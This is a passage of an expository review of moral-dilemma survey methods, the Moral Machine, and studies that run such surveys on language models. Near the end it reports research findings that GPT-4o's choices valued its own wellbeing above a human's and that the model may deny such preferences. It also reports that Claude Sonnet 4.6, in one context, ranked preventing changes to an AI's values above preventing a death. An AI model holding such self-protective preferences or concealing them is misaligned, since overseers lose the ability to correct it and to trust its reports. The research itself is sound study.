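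The totals also suggest that people who prefer a coin flip often lean toward one patient but would rather not act on it. For the second group to reach the first group's 83 percent, about 195 of the 275 coin flips, or 71 percent, would have to become votes for the more popular patient. The researchers give an extreme case in which the patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Most people flip a coin if they can, but when they have to choose, they overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker. A forced-choice survey would make it look as if people discriminate strongly over a single drink.

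To represent such answers, McElfresh and colleagues give each possible answer a score. In their simplest model, the score for choosing the first patient is the gap in value between the two patients, d. The score for choosing the second is −d, and the score for the coin is a threshold, λ. The chance of each answer is then

e^(its score) ÷ (e^d + e^−d + e^λ)

If d is 0.5 and λ is 1, the person picks the first patient 33 percent of the time, the second 12 percent, and the coin 55 percent. Without the coin, the same values can produce different forced-choice averages, depending on what the person does when they would have chosen it. Someone who reconsiders until one patient seems best will pick the first 73 percent of the time, while someone who picks at random in those cases will pick the first 60 percent of the time.

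In other versions of the model, people hesitate for different reasons, such as both patients seeming deserving, neither seeming deserving, or neither being better on every feature. The researchers fitted all the versions to a larger survey, in which 132 people per group each compared 40 pairs of patients. Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, 29 were best fitted by the closeness model and 22 by a model in which both patients seem deserving. A small neural network, which predicts answers without explaining them, did best for another 30. With only 20 answers to fit each person's model and 20 to test it, many of these classifications could be wrong, but no single reason seems to explain everyone's hesitation.

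The relative weights were similar whether or not people could flip a coin. Both groups favoured patients who were younger, drank less and had more dependents. The coin mainly changed how often people acted on these preferences. (Language models, by contrast, rarely express indecision, however researchers word the option, according to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025).)

### Text, pictures and virtual reality

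Most of these surveys use text or simple drawings, and people might judge differently if they saw the road. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, tested this with virtual driving like that in the 2017 study. In their first experiment, 85 people chose between single obstacles, either wearing a headset with about four seconds to decide or sitting at a monitor with no time limit. Everyone saw some trials as realistic street scenes and others as text on a grey background. In the second experiment, all 93 participants wore headsets, and the researchers also varied the time limit.

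In every condition, participants saved children about 90 percent of the time, women about 60 percent and the elderly about 10 percent. One clear difference appeared in the second experiment, where participants valued the elderly more in street scenes than in text. The shift was 4.6 in log-odds, compared with an overall penalty of 6.9 for being elderly. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the word "elderly" may reduce a person to their age. Another possible cause is that some participants found it hard to tell the elderly figures from other adults. Participants did not value children less in the street scenes, so realism doesn't seem to make people care less about age in general.

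A time limit of just over a second weakened the effects of age, much as time pressure had compressed the values in 2017. The four-second limit probably mattered less, because at least 72 percent of answers given without a limit took four seconds or less.

Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that text and virtual reality measure very similar things. But their evidence comparing headset with monitor is weak. The estimated change in the value of the elderly was 2.0, with an interval from −0.9 to 5.0, so the effect could be large. Every condition was also a forced choice, so they tested whether the medium matters but not whether the answer options do.

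The medium matters more in some other dilemmas. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers. In one experiment on the footbridge dilemma, 70 percent of participants pushed the man in virtual reality, while 20 percent endorsed doing so in a survey. The gap varies widely, with other experiments finding 63 against 10 percent and 54 against 41 percent.

The effect of the medium can change direction even in stories about everyday traffic. In *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), 457 professional ethicists rated the moral acceptability of drivers from 1 to 10. Some read the stories and others watched them as animated clips. In one story, a mother who is either caring or abusive takes her child to school. She either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red, and either arrives on time or has a minor collision.

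| Driver | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | 5.01 | 5.97 |
| Bad character | 3.95 | 2.25 |
| Follows the rule | 3.79 | 4.94 |
| Breaks the rule | 5.17 | 3.28 |
| No collision | 5.47 | 4.18 |
| Collision | 3.50 | 4.05 |

Readers rated rule-breakers above rule-followers, while viewers did the opposite. The collision mattered to readers but hardly at all to viewers. Cecchini and colleagues have no firm explanation for the readers' preference, which conflicts with an earlier study that used the same texts and a similar sample. They suspect that the clips' striking scenes of cruelty to a child or a stray dog distracted viewers from what happened later. They also excluded 43 percent of participants, mostly for incomplete or uniform answers.

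These ratings are of human drivers in situations where nobody dies, so they don't contradict the Moral Machine's result on lawful pedestrians. But they make it risky to assume that Sütfeld and colleagues' finding about age and sex extends to judgments about breaking rules.

### Putting the respondent in the scene

Moral Machine visitors judged as bystanders. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) asked 325 people, mostly young women, to imagine themselves as the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The car could hit an obstacle and kill its one passenger, or drive on and kill one, two, five or ten pedestrians. People in the pedestrian's role were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those in the passenger's role the least. In every role, however, willingness rose with the number of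 pedestrians, and most people said they would give up their own life to save many others. A later experiment with indirect questions found no sign that people said this only to look good.

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, found a smaller effect with one passenger and one pedestrian. People in the passenger's role sacrificed the pedestrian in 32.4 percent of cases, compared with 22.8 percent for those in the pedestrian's role. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, found no effect among 406 people. They suggest this is because their still pictures were less immersive than the virtual reality in earlier work. That can't be the whole explanation, since Mayer and colleagues found an effect with plain sketches, and Frank and colleagues found one with drawings adapted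 from the Moral Machine. It may matter more that Mayer and colleagues printed a reminder of the respondent's role under every picture.

Frank and colleagues also report a larger effect of time. People sacrificed the pedestrian in 21.5 percent of cases when they had five seconds to answer and 36.5 percent when they had thirty. But the researchers dropped slow answers from the first group and fast answers from the second, removing a quarter of the sample. People who found the choice easy therefore stayed in the first group but were dropped from the second, which could produce a difference even if the time limit had no effect.

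The Swedish survey left open whether its respondents wanted to protect pedestrians or only to keep the car from swerving. Frank and colleagues' results help answer this. In their first experiment, the car was heading for the pedestrian, and observers still spared the pedestrian 69 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the car's course, the preference did not clearly change. Concern for pedestrians therefore seems real, although its measured strength ranges from 55 percent on the Moral Machine to 78 percent in Sweden.

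Tolmeijer and colleagues let people answer "no preference", and they did so 18.9 percent of the time. That is far below the shares who chose equality in Bigman and Gray's questions, but Tolmeijer's scenarios varied only the number of people and the traffic light, which many respondents think should count. Answers varied with both. When the pedestrians outnumbered the passengers and the car had a red light, 81 percent wanted it to swerve and spare the pedestrians, compared with 46 percent when the pedestrians were fewer and the car had a green light.

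### One preference or several judgments

People may have a single set of preferences that each question format distorts in its own way. Some of the evidence fits this well. In Bigman and Gray's survey of 843 Americans, support for ignoring a feature was highest for sex, followed by fitness, status and age. The Moral Machine's effects for these features grow in the same order, from 0.12 for sex to 0.49 for age. The crossing signal doesn't fit this pattern, since it had the least support for being ignored but a smaller effect than age. Respondents may put it in a different category because, as Paulo and colleagues note, a jaywalker may be responsible for the dilemma.

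The results for the three wordings of the impartial answer support the same conclusion. On the log-odds scale, replacing "equally" with a specific rule lowers support for ignoring sex by 1.7 and for ignoring age by 1.6. In percentages, the drop looks much larger for age only because support for ignoring sex started so close to 100%. We would expect equal shifts if the wording left people's preferences unchanged and affected only how strong a preference must be before they act on it, as the threshold λ does in the kidney model. The intermediate wording fits less well, with drops of 1.3 for sex and 0.8 for age, and the samples differ, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

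But a single set of preferences can't fully explain people's answers. Most people would save women if they had to choose, and most also want cars to ignore sex. These answers are compatible because whom to save is a separate question from whether a machine should act on that preference. A forced choice can measure the first accurately and still be badly wrong about the second. No fixed correction can convert one into the other, since the threshold between them depends on the wording.

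The preference for saving more lives is the most consistent across formats. It remains with an equality option, a "no preference" option, the sliders and a change of role. The preference for lawful pedestrians remains under most of these changes, but not under Bigman and Gray's original wording. Preferences for women, fit people and executives largely disappear once people can ask for equal treatment, so the AMCEs for these groups are weak evidence of what people want a car to do.

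The results on age are the hardest to interpret. Offering more answer options does not produce a majority for saving the elderly, but the share of people who want a car to favour the young to any degree ranges from less than a quarter to nearly three fifths, depending on how the survey describes the alternative.

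## Repeated surveys of the same people

Researchers can also ask the same people exactly the same question again after a day or a week. The Moral Machine did not include such a repeat, so the evidence comes from smaller surveys about kidney transplants, sacrificial dilemmas and political choices.

### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session. To make them harder to recognise, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right.

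The study had two versions with different patient features. One recruited 30 people and the other 82, but the analysis included only the 19 and 52, respectively, who answered at least half of the 600 questions. People who stay that long may be more careful than those who drop out, so the general public's answers could be less stable.

The researchers measured response stability, the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer to a repeated question. In the larger study, stability averaged at least 99 percent on the three easy pairs, where one patient was clearly ahead, and 86 to 88 percent on the three pairs that divided participants. Only 5 of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time. Boerstler and colleagues summarise the share of changed answers to controversial cases as 10 to 18 percent, although the averages for the four pairs that actually split participants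 were 10 to 14 percent.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. After each choice in the larger study, a window named the chosen patient and let the participant go back, but participants went back in fewer than 2 percent of the repeated trials. On the divisive pairs, they also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair, unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average, and usual ones took 9.1 seconds.

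People changed their answers more often when the decision was a close call. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a preference vector to each person's answers and used it to score the two patients in each pair. On the divisive pairs, stability rose with the gap between the scores (a correlation of 0.43). This check is slightly circular, because someone who alternates between two patients will tend to get a preference vector that scores them about equally. A later study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this problem by fitting the vectors only to pairs that did not repeat, and still found that close calls were less stable.

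Surveying the same people repeatedly can also help explain why their choices split almost evenly. In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years for a kidney, while patient B would gain 20 years and had waited three. Patient A received 52.9 percent of the choices. If everyone had been undecided, with the same slight lean towards A, response stability would have averaged about 60 percent. It was 86 percent, so most of the split came from people who disagreed with one another fairly consistently. Boerstler and colleagues warn that unstable answers make A's lead uncertain. The small sample is a bigger problem, since even 52 people with perfectly stable answers would leave a standard error of about seven percentage points.

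The team also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6 percent of pairs, while models of two different people did so for 73.4 percent. This small gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, which makes them more accurate than models based on a single session. When the researchers simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule, models from different sessions still made the same prediction for only 88.6 percent of pairs. More than half of the disagreement within a person could therefore come from fitting a model to so few answers.

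### A larger study of changing models

*Moral Change or Noise?* reports a similar survey by several of the same researchers that described each patient by eight features. The analysis covers only those participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, 404 of 1,410. Sessions were about two days apart on average, and six pairs appeared twice in each session.

Participants departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured the same patient. Participants whose fitted models relied on many features were less consistent than those whose models relied on a few.

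The models fitted to a person's sessions also agreed less as the time between sessions grew. The correlation between time and agreement was only −0.12, so the length of the gap explains very little of the variation. Some people changed much more than others. The researchers split participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models; 147 people were in the more stable half on both, and 153 were in the less stable half on both.

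A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Part of these gaps is unavoidable because no model can predict which way a person will waver, so a higher error rate doesn't prove that a model has learned the wrong values.

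A more informative test used models trained on a single session to predict later ones. If a person's answers varied only because of a constant amount of noise, the error rate would stay level. In the unstable group, it rose significantly in three of four tests. That points to some real drift, though growing boredom could have the same effect. The researchers also report that this group's feature weights shifted more and more across sessions, but their measure adds up the changes between consecutive sessions, so it can only grow, even if the weights fluctuate around fixed values.

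### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

The kidney surveys require a choice between two patients. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) instead asked whether someone should cause one person's death to save five others. Participants rated six such dilemmas on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then rated them again 6 to 8 days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make people less likely to remember the stories. They recruited 461 people, analysed 288 after the second round, and had 241 left after a third.

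Between the first two rounds, an average of 14 percent of participants reversed their judgment by crossing the midpoint of the scale, with a range of 8 to 20 percent across dilemmas. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so few were small adjustments around the middle. Many people reversed themselves once or twice, and 46 percent never did.

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that answers to such dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two standard questionnaires about morality, even though the dilemmas deliberately set moral concerns against each other, which might have made the answers unusually unstable.

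### How random changes shrink an average

Random changes in people's answers don't cancel out in a large survey when there are only two answers to choose from. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 people want to spare a younger group and 200 want to spare an older one, and that each answer has a 10 percent chance of flipping. The younger group loses 80 votes and gains only 20, so the survey records 740. The AMCE falls from 0.60 to 0.48. If t is the chance that an answer flips, the multiplier is again 1 − 2t, or 0.8 here.

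Researchers can estimate t from how often people give the same answer when asked twice:

t = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) ÷ 2

If two answers agree 85 percent of the time, t is about 0.08 and the multiplier 1 − 2t is about 0.84. An observed AMCE of 0.49 would imply a true one of about 0.59. The share of choices that spare the young would rise from about 75 to 79 percent.

This agreement rate differs from response stability, which is how often someone gives their usual answer. Someone with a response stability of 85 percent will give matching answers to the same question asked twice only 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5 percent of the time. Their t is 0.15, so an observed value of 0.49 would imply a corrected value of 0.70. Using 85 percent as the agreement rate in the formula would instead give 0.59, which corrects for only about half of the shrinkage.

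Response stability also depends on the number of repetitions. If a person answers a question twice at random, the answers will match half the time, for a stability of 100 percent, and differ half the time, for a stability of 50 percent. The average is 75 percent, which sounds fairly reliable even though the answers are random. With 20 repetitions, the same person would average about 59 percent.

### Correcting the average

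Clayton and colleagues turned this reasoning into a method for conjoint surveys. Researchers repeat the first question at the end of the survey with the two profiles swapped. They calculate the agreement rate across respondents, use it to estimate t, and divide the observed AMCE by 1 − 2t. Because t is an estimate, the corrected value has a wider confidence interval. None of their respondents reported noticing a repeated question.

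An existing survey without repeated questions can sometimes be corrected too. Some pairs of questions differ in three features, others in four or more, and people's answers agree more often when the questions are more alike. The researchers draw a line through these agreement rates and extend it to zero differences. In all eight political science studies they repeated, the result was close to the agreement they measured directly. A version of this method might work for the Moral Machine, but its scenarios also vary in the number and type of characters, so someone would first have to decide how to count differences.

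Repeating a survey detects only errors that vary from one answer to the next. If a respondent always mistakes the icon of an elderly man for a younger adult, the repeated answers will match and the mistake will look like a preference.

The correction always moves a single AMCE estimate away from zero, so it can reverse a result only when researchers compare groups with different error rates. In Clayton and colleagues' surveys, younger, male and non-white respondents often gave less consistent answers. Across 1,870 comparisons between groups, the correction widened the gap in 82 percent, narrowed it in 12 percent and reversed it in 5 percent.

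The same problem could affect comparisons between countries. Suppose two countries both have a true age effect of 0.60, but people give the same answer again 85 percent of the time in one and 70 percent in the other. The measured effects would be 0.50 and 0.38. Most countries' age effects in the Moral Machine lie between about 0.4 and 0.6, so a gap of 0.12 would look like a substantial cultural difference.

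### When some questions are noisier than others

Using one value of t for a whole survey assumes that errors are about equally common on every question. Clayton and colleagues tested this with 48 pairs of news articles that differed in source and headline. They measured agreement for each pair in two separate samples and found no clear sign that the same pairs were unreliable in both. In other experiments, agreement varied noticeably only when they made the profiles highly artificial.

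In the kidney studies, by contrast, answers were almost perfectly stable on easy pairs and much less stable on hard ones. The findings are compatible because the kidney studies included some pairs chosen to have an obvious answer, while random combinations of a source and a headline seldom produce one. The news experiment also had only about 50 respondents per pair in one sample and 100 in the other, so it could have missed differences of a few percentage points, but it is unlikely to have missed a gap as large as the one between easy and hard kidney pairs.

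Moral Machine questions probably resemble the kidney cases in this respect. Choosing between five people and five pets is easy for most visitors, but other choices may be much harder. If so, errors shrink some effects more than others and can change how the effects rank. The error rates in this table are invented but plausible given the kidney studies.

| Respondents tended to spare | Published AMCE | Assumed chance of error | Corrected AMCE |
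|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 2% | 0.60 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 5% | 0.57 |
| The young over the elderly | 0.49 | 10% | 0.61 |

Age moves from third place to first. Nobody knows the actual error rates for these questions, so the table doesn't show that the published order is wrong. But the three effects are close enough that modest differences in noise could change their order. A single correction for the whole survey could not reveal this, because it multiplies every effect by the same number and so leaves the order unchanged.

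Error rates can also differ between people with opposite views on a single question. If people who would spare the elderly find the choice harder than people who would spare the young, a larger share of them will mistakenly give an answer that doesn't match their view. Dividing by 1 − 2t would then not recover the true average.

### Noise or a change of mind

The correction treats every changed answer as a mistake, even when a person has reconsidered and both answers were accurate at the time.

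Political scientists have long argued over why people give different answers when asked the same question again. *Measuring Issue Preferences* (2017) describes two main interpretations. Philip Converse's is that many respondents have no real attitude to report, and the other is that they have one but the survey measures it with error. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, draw on 59 surveys and reject both nonexistent preferences and flawed questions as the explanation. They report that about 25 percent of people answer differently the second time, a figure survey researchers have found for at least 75 years.

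If answers changed because people were gradually changing their minds, answers given a week apart should agree less often than answers given a few minutes apart. In Clayton and colleagues' eight repeated studies, answers given moments apart agreed 77 percent of the time on average. In a separate survey about political candidates, answers given about a week apart agreed 79.5 percent of the time. The surveys differ in other ways, but this comparison shows no sign that waiting a week made answers much less stable.

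Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked more directly for changes that came from reflection. They reasoned that someone who changes their mind for a reason should usually keep the new view. But people who reversed their judgment between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again in the third. About 16 percent of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on at least one, and they accounted for only roughly 19 percent of the reversals. People can misjudge why they changed an answer, and a few lasting changes could be hidden among many random ones, but the results make it unlikely that reflection explains most of the reversals.

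In other cases, researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether the earlier or later ones better reflect people's values. The steadiest participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and looking for a shortcut, which would make their early answers the better guide. Or practice may have helped them work out what they cared about, which would favour the later answers. To find out, researchers would have to ask people why they changed.

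Someone may also alternate between two patients because they see them as equally deserving. A person who chooses patient A 60 percent of the time may have only a slight preference, or may want a coin flip, as many participants did in the kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues. If everyone answered this way, two answers from the same person would match 52 percent of the time, t would be 0.4, and the corrected share for patient A would be 100 percent. That correctly counts which way people lean, but it makes a weak lean look like a unanimous verdict. If instead 60 percent of people always chose A and the rest always chose B, each person's answers would always match and the corrected share would stay at 60 percent.

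Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that their correction depends on why people's answers change. If each profile's value to a person really fluctuates, and the person always picks the one they value more at the time, then no answer is a mistake and researchers should not apply the correction. The model behind value-of-life coefficients can be read this way. Clayton and colleagues think this account fits most conjoint surveys poorly, partly because experiments have often found that people break the rules of consistent choice it relies on. They also consider the view that only the recorded choices matter, so there is no hidden preference to recover. They point out that a researcher who accepts this view has to accept that the same survey could give different results on Wednesday and Thursday, with no basis for choosing between them.

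Adding respondents would not correct the shrinkage, which is a systematic error, or determine which answer should count. Asking each person the same question repeatedly does reduce noise. If 15 percent of answers are random errors, taking each person's majority answer over five sessions reduces the error rate to just under 3 percent. But if a participant chooses patient A in the first three sessions, then thinks the matter over and chooses patient B in the last two, the majority rule would record a preference for A that the participant has given up.

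## The same surveys put to language models

Researchers have asked large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, such questions in two ways. Some run thousands of Moral Machine scenarios through a model, compute its nine AMCEs, and measure how far these are from the human averages. Others ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, fit a value scale to its choices, and calculate exchange rates, such as how many American lives equal one Japanese life on that scale.

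### Nine AMCEs for each model

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) set out the procedure for the first use. A program generated 50,000 scenarios by the Moral Machine's rules and put them into text, because the models could not read pictures. Each text lists who dies and who survives in two cases, and the model must answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Some of the wording is less neutral than a picture. For example, the text describes pedestrians who cross on red as "flouting the law".

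Takemoto computed the AMCEs with the original team's code and compared them with the human ones by straight-line distance:

distance = √(sum over the nine effects of (model's AMCE − people's AMCE)²)

A perfect match gives a distance of 0. For comparison with the results that follow, a model that answered by flipping a coin would have nine AMCEs of zero, so its distance from the published human values would be √(0.58² + 0.51² + … + 0.06²), or about 1.07.

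bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models, most of them with 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios each. The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models, which users can reach only through the maker's service, and 1.2 for open models, which anyone can download. So the typical open model was further from people than a coin. Among open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the median was also 0.9.

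Newer versions were not reliably closer to people:

| Model (maker) | Earlier version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0.6 (January 2024) | 0.8 (April 2024) |
| Claude Sonnet (Anthropic) | 1.2 (version 3) | 0.9 (version 3.5), 1.0 (3.5, October 2024) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 0.9 (preview, April 2024) | 1.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters (Meta) | 0.7 (version 3) | 0.7 (version 3.1), 0.8 (version 3.3) |
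| Llama, 8 billion parameters (Meta) | 0.8 (version 3) | 1.6 (version 3.1) |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters (Google) | 1.1 (version 1) | 1.2 (version 1.1), 2.0 (version 2) |

Individual effects changed even more. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash had an AMCE of −0.7 for sparing pedestrians over passengers, and the next had +0.7. In direct choices between the two, the first version spared pedestrians about 15 percent of the time and the next about 85 percent.

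In January 2026, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* reported on 75 model configurations with between 0.27 and 1,000 billion parameters. Standard models answered 10,000 scenarios, and models that reason at length before answering got 5,000. Distance fell with size roughly as

distance ∝ size^−0.10

A model ten times as large is therefore about 21 percent closer to people, and one about a thousand times as large is half as far away. The simplest fitted line gives a distance of about 1.4 for a model with one billion parameters and about 0.7 for one with 1,000 billion. It crosses the coin-flip distance at around 15 billion parameters.

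Model size explains only half of the variation, and a logarithmic curve fits almost as well as the power law (R² of 0.47 against 0.50), so calling the relationship a "law" overstates it. The sizes of the proprietary models are third-party estimates. Models with extended reasoning were closer to people, mainly among the smaller models. Release date made no difference after accounting for size, though nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

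Larger models may come closer to the human average partly because they read the scenarios more accurately. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, tended to spare the smaller group. When Takemoto asked it to justify such choices, it often answered that fewer people would die, which was false. A model that miscounts the victims will end up far from the human average on sparing the larger group, even if it shares the preference for saving more people.

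### What a short distance means

GPT-4's AMCEs for species and numbers were above 0.9, well beyond the human values. Takemoto suggests that models may make more uncompromising decisions than people do. But random errors and disagreement between people both pull the human averages toward zero. A visitor who always saved humans over pets would have an AMCE of 1 for species. Testing whether GPT-4 is unusually uncompromising would require comparing it with individual people, but each person answered too few questions for that.

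A model can also differ from the human averages because it does what most people ask for. Given the option, most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and social status. A model that ignored these traits and matched the published averages on everything else would have a distance of √(0.35² + 0.16² + 0.12²) = 0.40, and would score worse than a model that copied people's forced choices.

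Even the ranking of models can depend on the survey's pairing rule. For example, adding questions with similar groups on both sides would halve the effect of age on people's choices, but not the effect of numbers. Suppose two models match people on seven effects. Age affects model A's choices less than people's, and numbers affect model B's choices more than people's.

| | AMCE for age | AMCE for numbers | Distance from people |
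|---|---|---|---|
| **Published pairing rule** | | | |
| People | 0.49 | 0.51 | |
| Model A | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| **Similar groups added** | | | |
| People | 0.245 | 0.51 | |
| Model A | 0.095 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Model B | 0.245 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Model B is closer to people under the first rule and model A is closer under the second, even though all the answers to the original questions are the same. The order also reverses if researchers halve only the human effects and test the models with the original pairs, which gives distances of about 0.36 for model A and 0.47 for model B. A gap of 0.1 between two real models, which is typical of the differences between versions, is too small to show whose judgments are closer to people's.

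### Robots and country averages

The June 2026 audit *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* judged language models against national averages instead of the world average. It tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in the role of a robot deciding whom to help first. In one scenario, a therapy robot can calm either three dementia patients or one. In another, it can give a rehabilitation session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient.

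The researchers used nine scenarios, three each on numbers, age and status. They ran them in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. With four kinds of instruction and 100 repetitions, they collected 57,600 decisions.

The website's country scores are rescaled AMCEs, so they can't be compared directly with how often a model picks the larger group. The researchers compared only the order of the countries. If Moral Machine visitors from the United States favoured the larger group more strongly than those from Japan, a model should also favour it more often in the American version. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is

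τ = (pairs of countries in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

Ties count only in the denominator of τ. Across all models, τ was 0.086, close to the zero expected if the models' order were unrelated to the human order. It was 0.315 for Mistral Large, 0.069 for Gemini, 0.009 for GPT-4o and −0.051 for DeepSeek R1.

The low scores may be due to easy scenarios rather than to errors in how the models represent each country. The audit classed 163 results as showing no difference between countries, and in 143 of them the model had picked the larger, younger or higher-status party all 100 times. People in all four countries lean the same way on these questions and differ only in how strongly. Many Japanese respondents might also choose three patients over one every time, so a scenario this easy can't test whether a model represents the Japanese preference as weaker.

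The larger, younger or higher-status party was also always listed first, as option A. To check for a bias toward the first option, the researchers subtracted the same amount from every rate. This subtraction could hardly change the order of the countries, so the check would miss a bias that is stronger in one language than in another.

Instructions that included examples of local attitudes raised τ to 0.319. But the researchers had written those examples to match the same Moral Machine scores, which gave the models part of the answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the examples produced a τ of −0.079.

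A model's preferences about status can depend heavily on the scenario. In 9 of 16 care results, GPT-4o always put the homeless patient before the chief executive, but in 14 of 16 service results, it always rebooked a celebrity's ticket before an ordinary traveller's. An average over the two scenarios would not accurately describe its choices in either.

### From choices to exchange rates

The best-known example of the second use is *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and told the models to reply only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options to cancel any preference for one letter.

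To turn the answers into a scale, they used a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It works much like the value-of-life coefficients fitted to drivers' choices, but uses a bell curve and gives each outcome two numbers: an average utility μ and a spread σ. The spread describes how much the outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next. Then

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

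where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. If x has an average of 1.0, y has an average of 0.4, and both have a spread of 0.5, the result is Φ(0.85), so the model should choose x about 80 percent of the time.

For exchange rates, the outcomes are quantities, such as N lives saved in a given country. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each country's utilities:

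utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

The logarithm means that going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. Two quantities are equal in value when their curves give the same utility. If both countries have the same slope a, one life in country 2 is worth

e^((b₂ − b₁) ÷ a)

lives in country 1. With a slope of 0.5 and a gap of 1.15 between the b values, that is e^2.3, or about 10. With a slope of 1, the same gap gives only 3.2. A striking exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from a weak response to the number of lives.

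If the slopes differ, the rate also depends on the quantity. For example, if country 1 has a = 0.5 and b = 0, while country 2 has a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, one life in country 2 is worth about 1.8 lives in country 1, but 1,000 lives in country 2 are worth about 458 in country 1.

Mazeika and colleagues combined comparisons in both directions so that the rate from good A to good B is the inverse of the rate from B to A, and stated all rates relative to one pivot good, such as lives in the United States. They averaged over models or goods using the geometric mean, which avoids the contradictions that ordinary averages of ratios produce. They dropped any good whose utilities did not fit the logarithmic curve well.

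Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's answers valued about ten American lives the same as one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives the same as one atheist's. The answers also implied a higher value for GPT-4o's own wellbeing than for a middle-class American's. The researchers note that the model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

### Changing the task around the question

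Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the scale depends on wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the instructions, relabelled the options, and placed the question within unrelated software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from the different versions were highly correlated.

However, exchange rates can be unstable even when correlations over a long list of outcomes are high. Neighbouring items can move while most of the list stays in order, and the exponential in the formula magnifies small movements. With a slope of 0.5, a shift of 0.1 in the gap between two countries changes their exchange rate by 22 percent.

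Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task instead of the wording. Five models had to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. They could reason briefly before choosing. Each model compared every pair of 50 outcomes ten times in each order, in each of the five conditions, for a total of 122,500 choices.

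The overall ranking changed little, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rankings of lives saved in different regions were among the least stable. For Qwen3-30B, the correlation on those outcomes between the two most different contexts was only 0.42, while for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 0.96.

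Claude was the least stable model overall. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI system's values above preventing a single death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions for the video blog and in none for the other contexts.

Exchange rates moved too:

| Model | Largest rate ÷ smallest rate across five contexts, median pair of outcomes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.69 |
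| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 |
| Average | 2.47 |

Trhlik and colleagues calculate an exchange rate by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's, so these figures are not numbers of lives. If preventing a death has a utility of 3 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 1.5, the rate is 2. Such ratios become erratic when the second outcome's utility is close to zero, which probably explains part of the most extreme shifts (a factor of 38 or more for one pair in twenty). Comparing the highest of five values with the lowest also exaggerates the typical change. Between two contexts, the rate for the median pair changed by a factor of 1.55 on average.

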